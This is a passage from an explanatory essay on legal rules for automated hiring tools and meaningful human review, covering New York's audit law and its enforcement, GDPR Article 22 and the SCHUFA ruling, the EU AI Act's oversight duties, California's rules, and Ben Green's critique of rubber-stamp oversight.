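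The audits that employers did publish were suspiciously favourable. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios the Cornell team found were below 0.8. (The paper gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, but these counts imply nearly 98%.) In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This could be rational, because the maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation, while a low ratio could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination suit.

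### The city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found DCWP's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. They also made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

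All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the comparison shows that the city missed defects in the audits it read, but not how many employers had wrongly decided they didn't need one. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to look for possible violations beyond those raised in complaints, or to find out why it received so few complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

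The city may now be more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. But most of the initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service. To enforce the law better, investigators would still have to find out how recruiters use a score, for example by comparing the tool's output with final decisions and interviewing the people who made them.

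### When a score is already a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

Employers could try to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click a button. European data protection authorities partly addressed this in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, which say that human involvement must be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each application is unlikely to do so unless the relevant data is very simple. The UK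 has since written a similar standard, "meaningful human involvement", into statute.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a low score predicting how likely she was to repay. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions.

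The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low enough score almost always led to a refusal. The judges reasoned that applicants could otherwise be left without an explanation of their score, because the agency could refuse to give one on the grounds that it hadn't decided anything, and the lender didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

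The same gap exists in hiring when an employer buys scores from a vendor. The ten-second recruiter follows 98% of the tool's rejections, which is close to "almost all cases", so the vendor's rejection label could count as the decision even though a person approved it. It wouldn't matter that recruiters look carefully at the applicants the tool passes, since a good credit score doesn't guarantee a loan either.

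The judgment's reach is less certain. The Court set no percentage, and it was interpreting a finding about what lenders did, not a study of how much the score influenced them. If most of the 500 applicants lacked a required licence, the recruiter might have rejected nearly all of them without the tool. When an employer builds and runs its own tool, one organisation holds both the score and the decision, so the Court's argument about a gap between two companies has less force.

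Even if Article 22 applies, an employer can reject applicants automatically with their explicit consent, under a law that authorises it, or when it is necessary for entering into a contract. The authorities accept in their guidelines that a company with tens of thousands of applications might need to screen out irrelevant ones automatically. But applicants must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, at least when the employer relies on consent or contractual necessity.

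### A duty to oversee the software

Under the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, employers can't avoid the main hiring rules by adding a human reviewer. The Act classifies systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. This category excludes systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that do a narrow preparatory task, unless they profile people. A tool that uses personal data to predict how well applicants would perform is therefore high-risk whether or not the recruiter follows its recommendations.

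Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system, particularly when it makes recommendations for people to act on. Article 14 calls this tendency automation bias, a term few laws mention.

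Requiring awareness of automation bias is a modest demand. An interface could permanently display a reminder about it and still present 500 rejections with a single button to approve each one. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, participants who had read a warning about errors checked some things more but did not make better choices.

Article 26 also places duties on employers, whom the Act calls deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor how the system works, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and tell applicants that the system makes or helps make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their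 fundamental rights.

The recruiter who spends ten seconds on each application doesn't clearly break these rules, because the Act sets no minimum review time or override rate. If the recruiter has been trained and can reverse the tool's rejections, the employer has formally met several of the requirements. A regulator could argue that someone who must get through 500 applications in 83 minutes lacks the necessary support. The logs could support this argument if they record how long each application was open.

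None of these duties binds employers yet. They were due to apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU rule on whether a person really made the decision.

### What California expects of a reviewer

California's privacy agency adopted the most concrete definition of human involvement in 2025. Its rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide "without human involvement". To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

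The recruiter has the authority but probably fails the second condition, and might fail the first too if the dashboard shows a label without explaining what it measures. The test suits automation bias better than New York's because it depends on what the reviewer knows and does, not on the weight an employer assigns to a score. But it doesn't measure how much the tool influences the reviewer, so a recruiter who understands the tool and reads every CV for five minutes would count as fully involved even if each label still swayed them.

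An earlier California draft also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. The final version dropped that category, so, like New York's rule, it covers fewer of the tools that leave people a real but limited role in the decision.

California's rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, which leaves out most small employers. Businesses that already use covered technology for hiring have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify applicants before using it, explain on request how it reached its result, and let applicants opt out unless an exception applies. One exception is for employers that let applicants appeal to a qualified human reviewer. Another is for hiring tools that assess only a person's ability to do the job, if they work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate.

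California's employment discrimination rules are broader than the privacy rules. Since October 2025 they have covered systems that merely "facilitate" human decisions, and they require employers to keep the related data for four years. An employer can therefore fall outside the privacy rules because its recruiter is sufficiently involved in the decision, but still be held responsible for the tool's effect on applicants.

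In 2026, before its AI law had taken effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one that applies from 1 January 2027. The new law covers technology that materially influences important decisions, including hiring, and lets people seek human review of an adverse result.

### Oversight as a cover for bad tools

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that requirements like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and compared what they expect of people with the evidence on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight the policies assign to them. The policies make it easier to adopt a faulty tool, because officials can promise that a person will catch its mistakes, and that person takes the blame for any they miss.

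Green's argument about governments also applies to hiring. An employer might hesitate to let software reject 500 people by itself. Adding a recruiter who changes only ten outcomes makes the process look safer and may take it outside New York's law. The employer also benefits from recording those ten overrides, whether or not they were correct. Where human involvement exempts an employer from a law, the easiest way to qualify is to produce evidence of involvement, which doesn't necessarily improve decisions.

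He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before using it. The public would have a chance to review that case. An employer could gather such evidence by planting mistakes in the algorithm's recommendations and measuring how many its recruiters catch while working at their usual speed.

There are reasons to involve people besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, distinguishes several roles a person can have, including correcting mistakes, taking responsibility and treating the people affected with dignity. A legal duty to oversee a tool also makes it harder for an employer and a vendor to each claim that the other made the decision. An applicant whose CV the software misread also needs someone with the power to correct the mistake.

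The case for appeals is stronger than the case for routine approval. Applicants who appeal can point out what the tool missed, and the reviewer can spend much longer on each case because there are fewer of them. If 15 of the 490 rejected applicants appealed and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take five hours, compared with 163 hours for all 490. The reviewer would ideally be someone new who judges the application before seeing the tool's label, since the first recruiter has already agreed with that label.

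But applicants will appeal only if they know that software was involved and suspect that it made a mistake. New York's experience suggests that few will complain. Green's objection still holds for the other 475 people, whose only human review lasted ten seconds.
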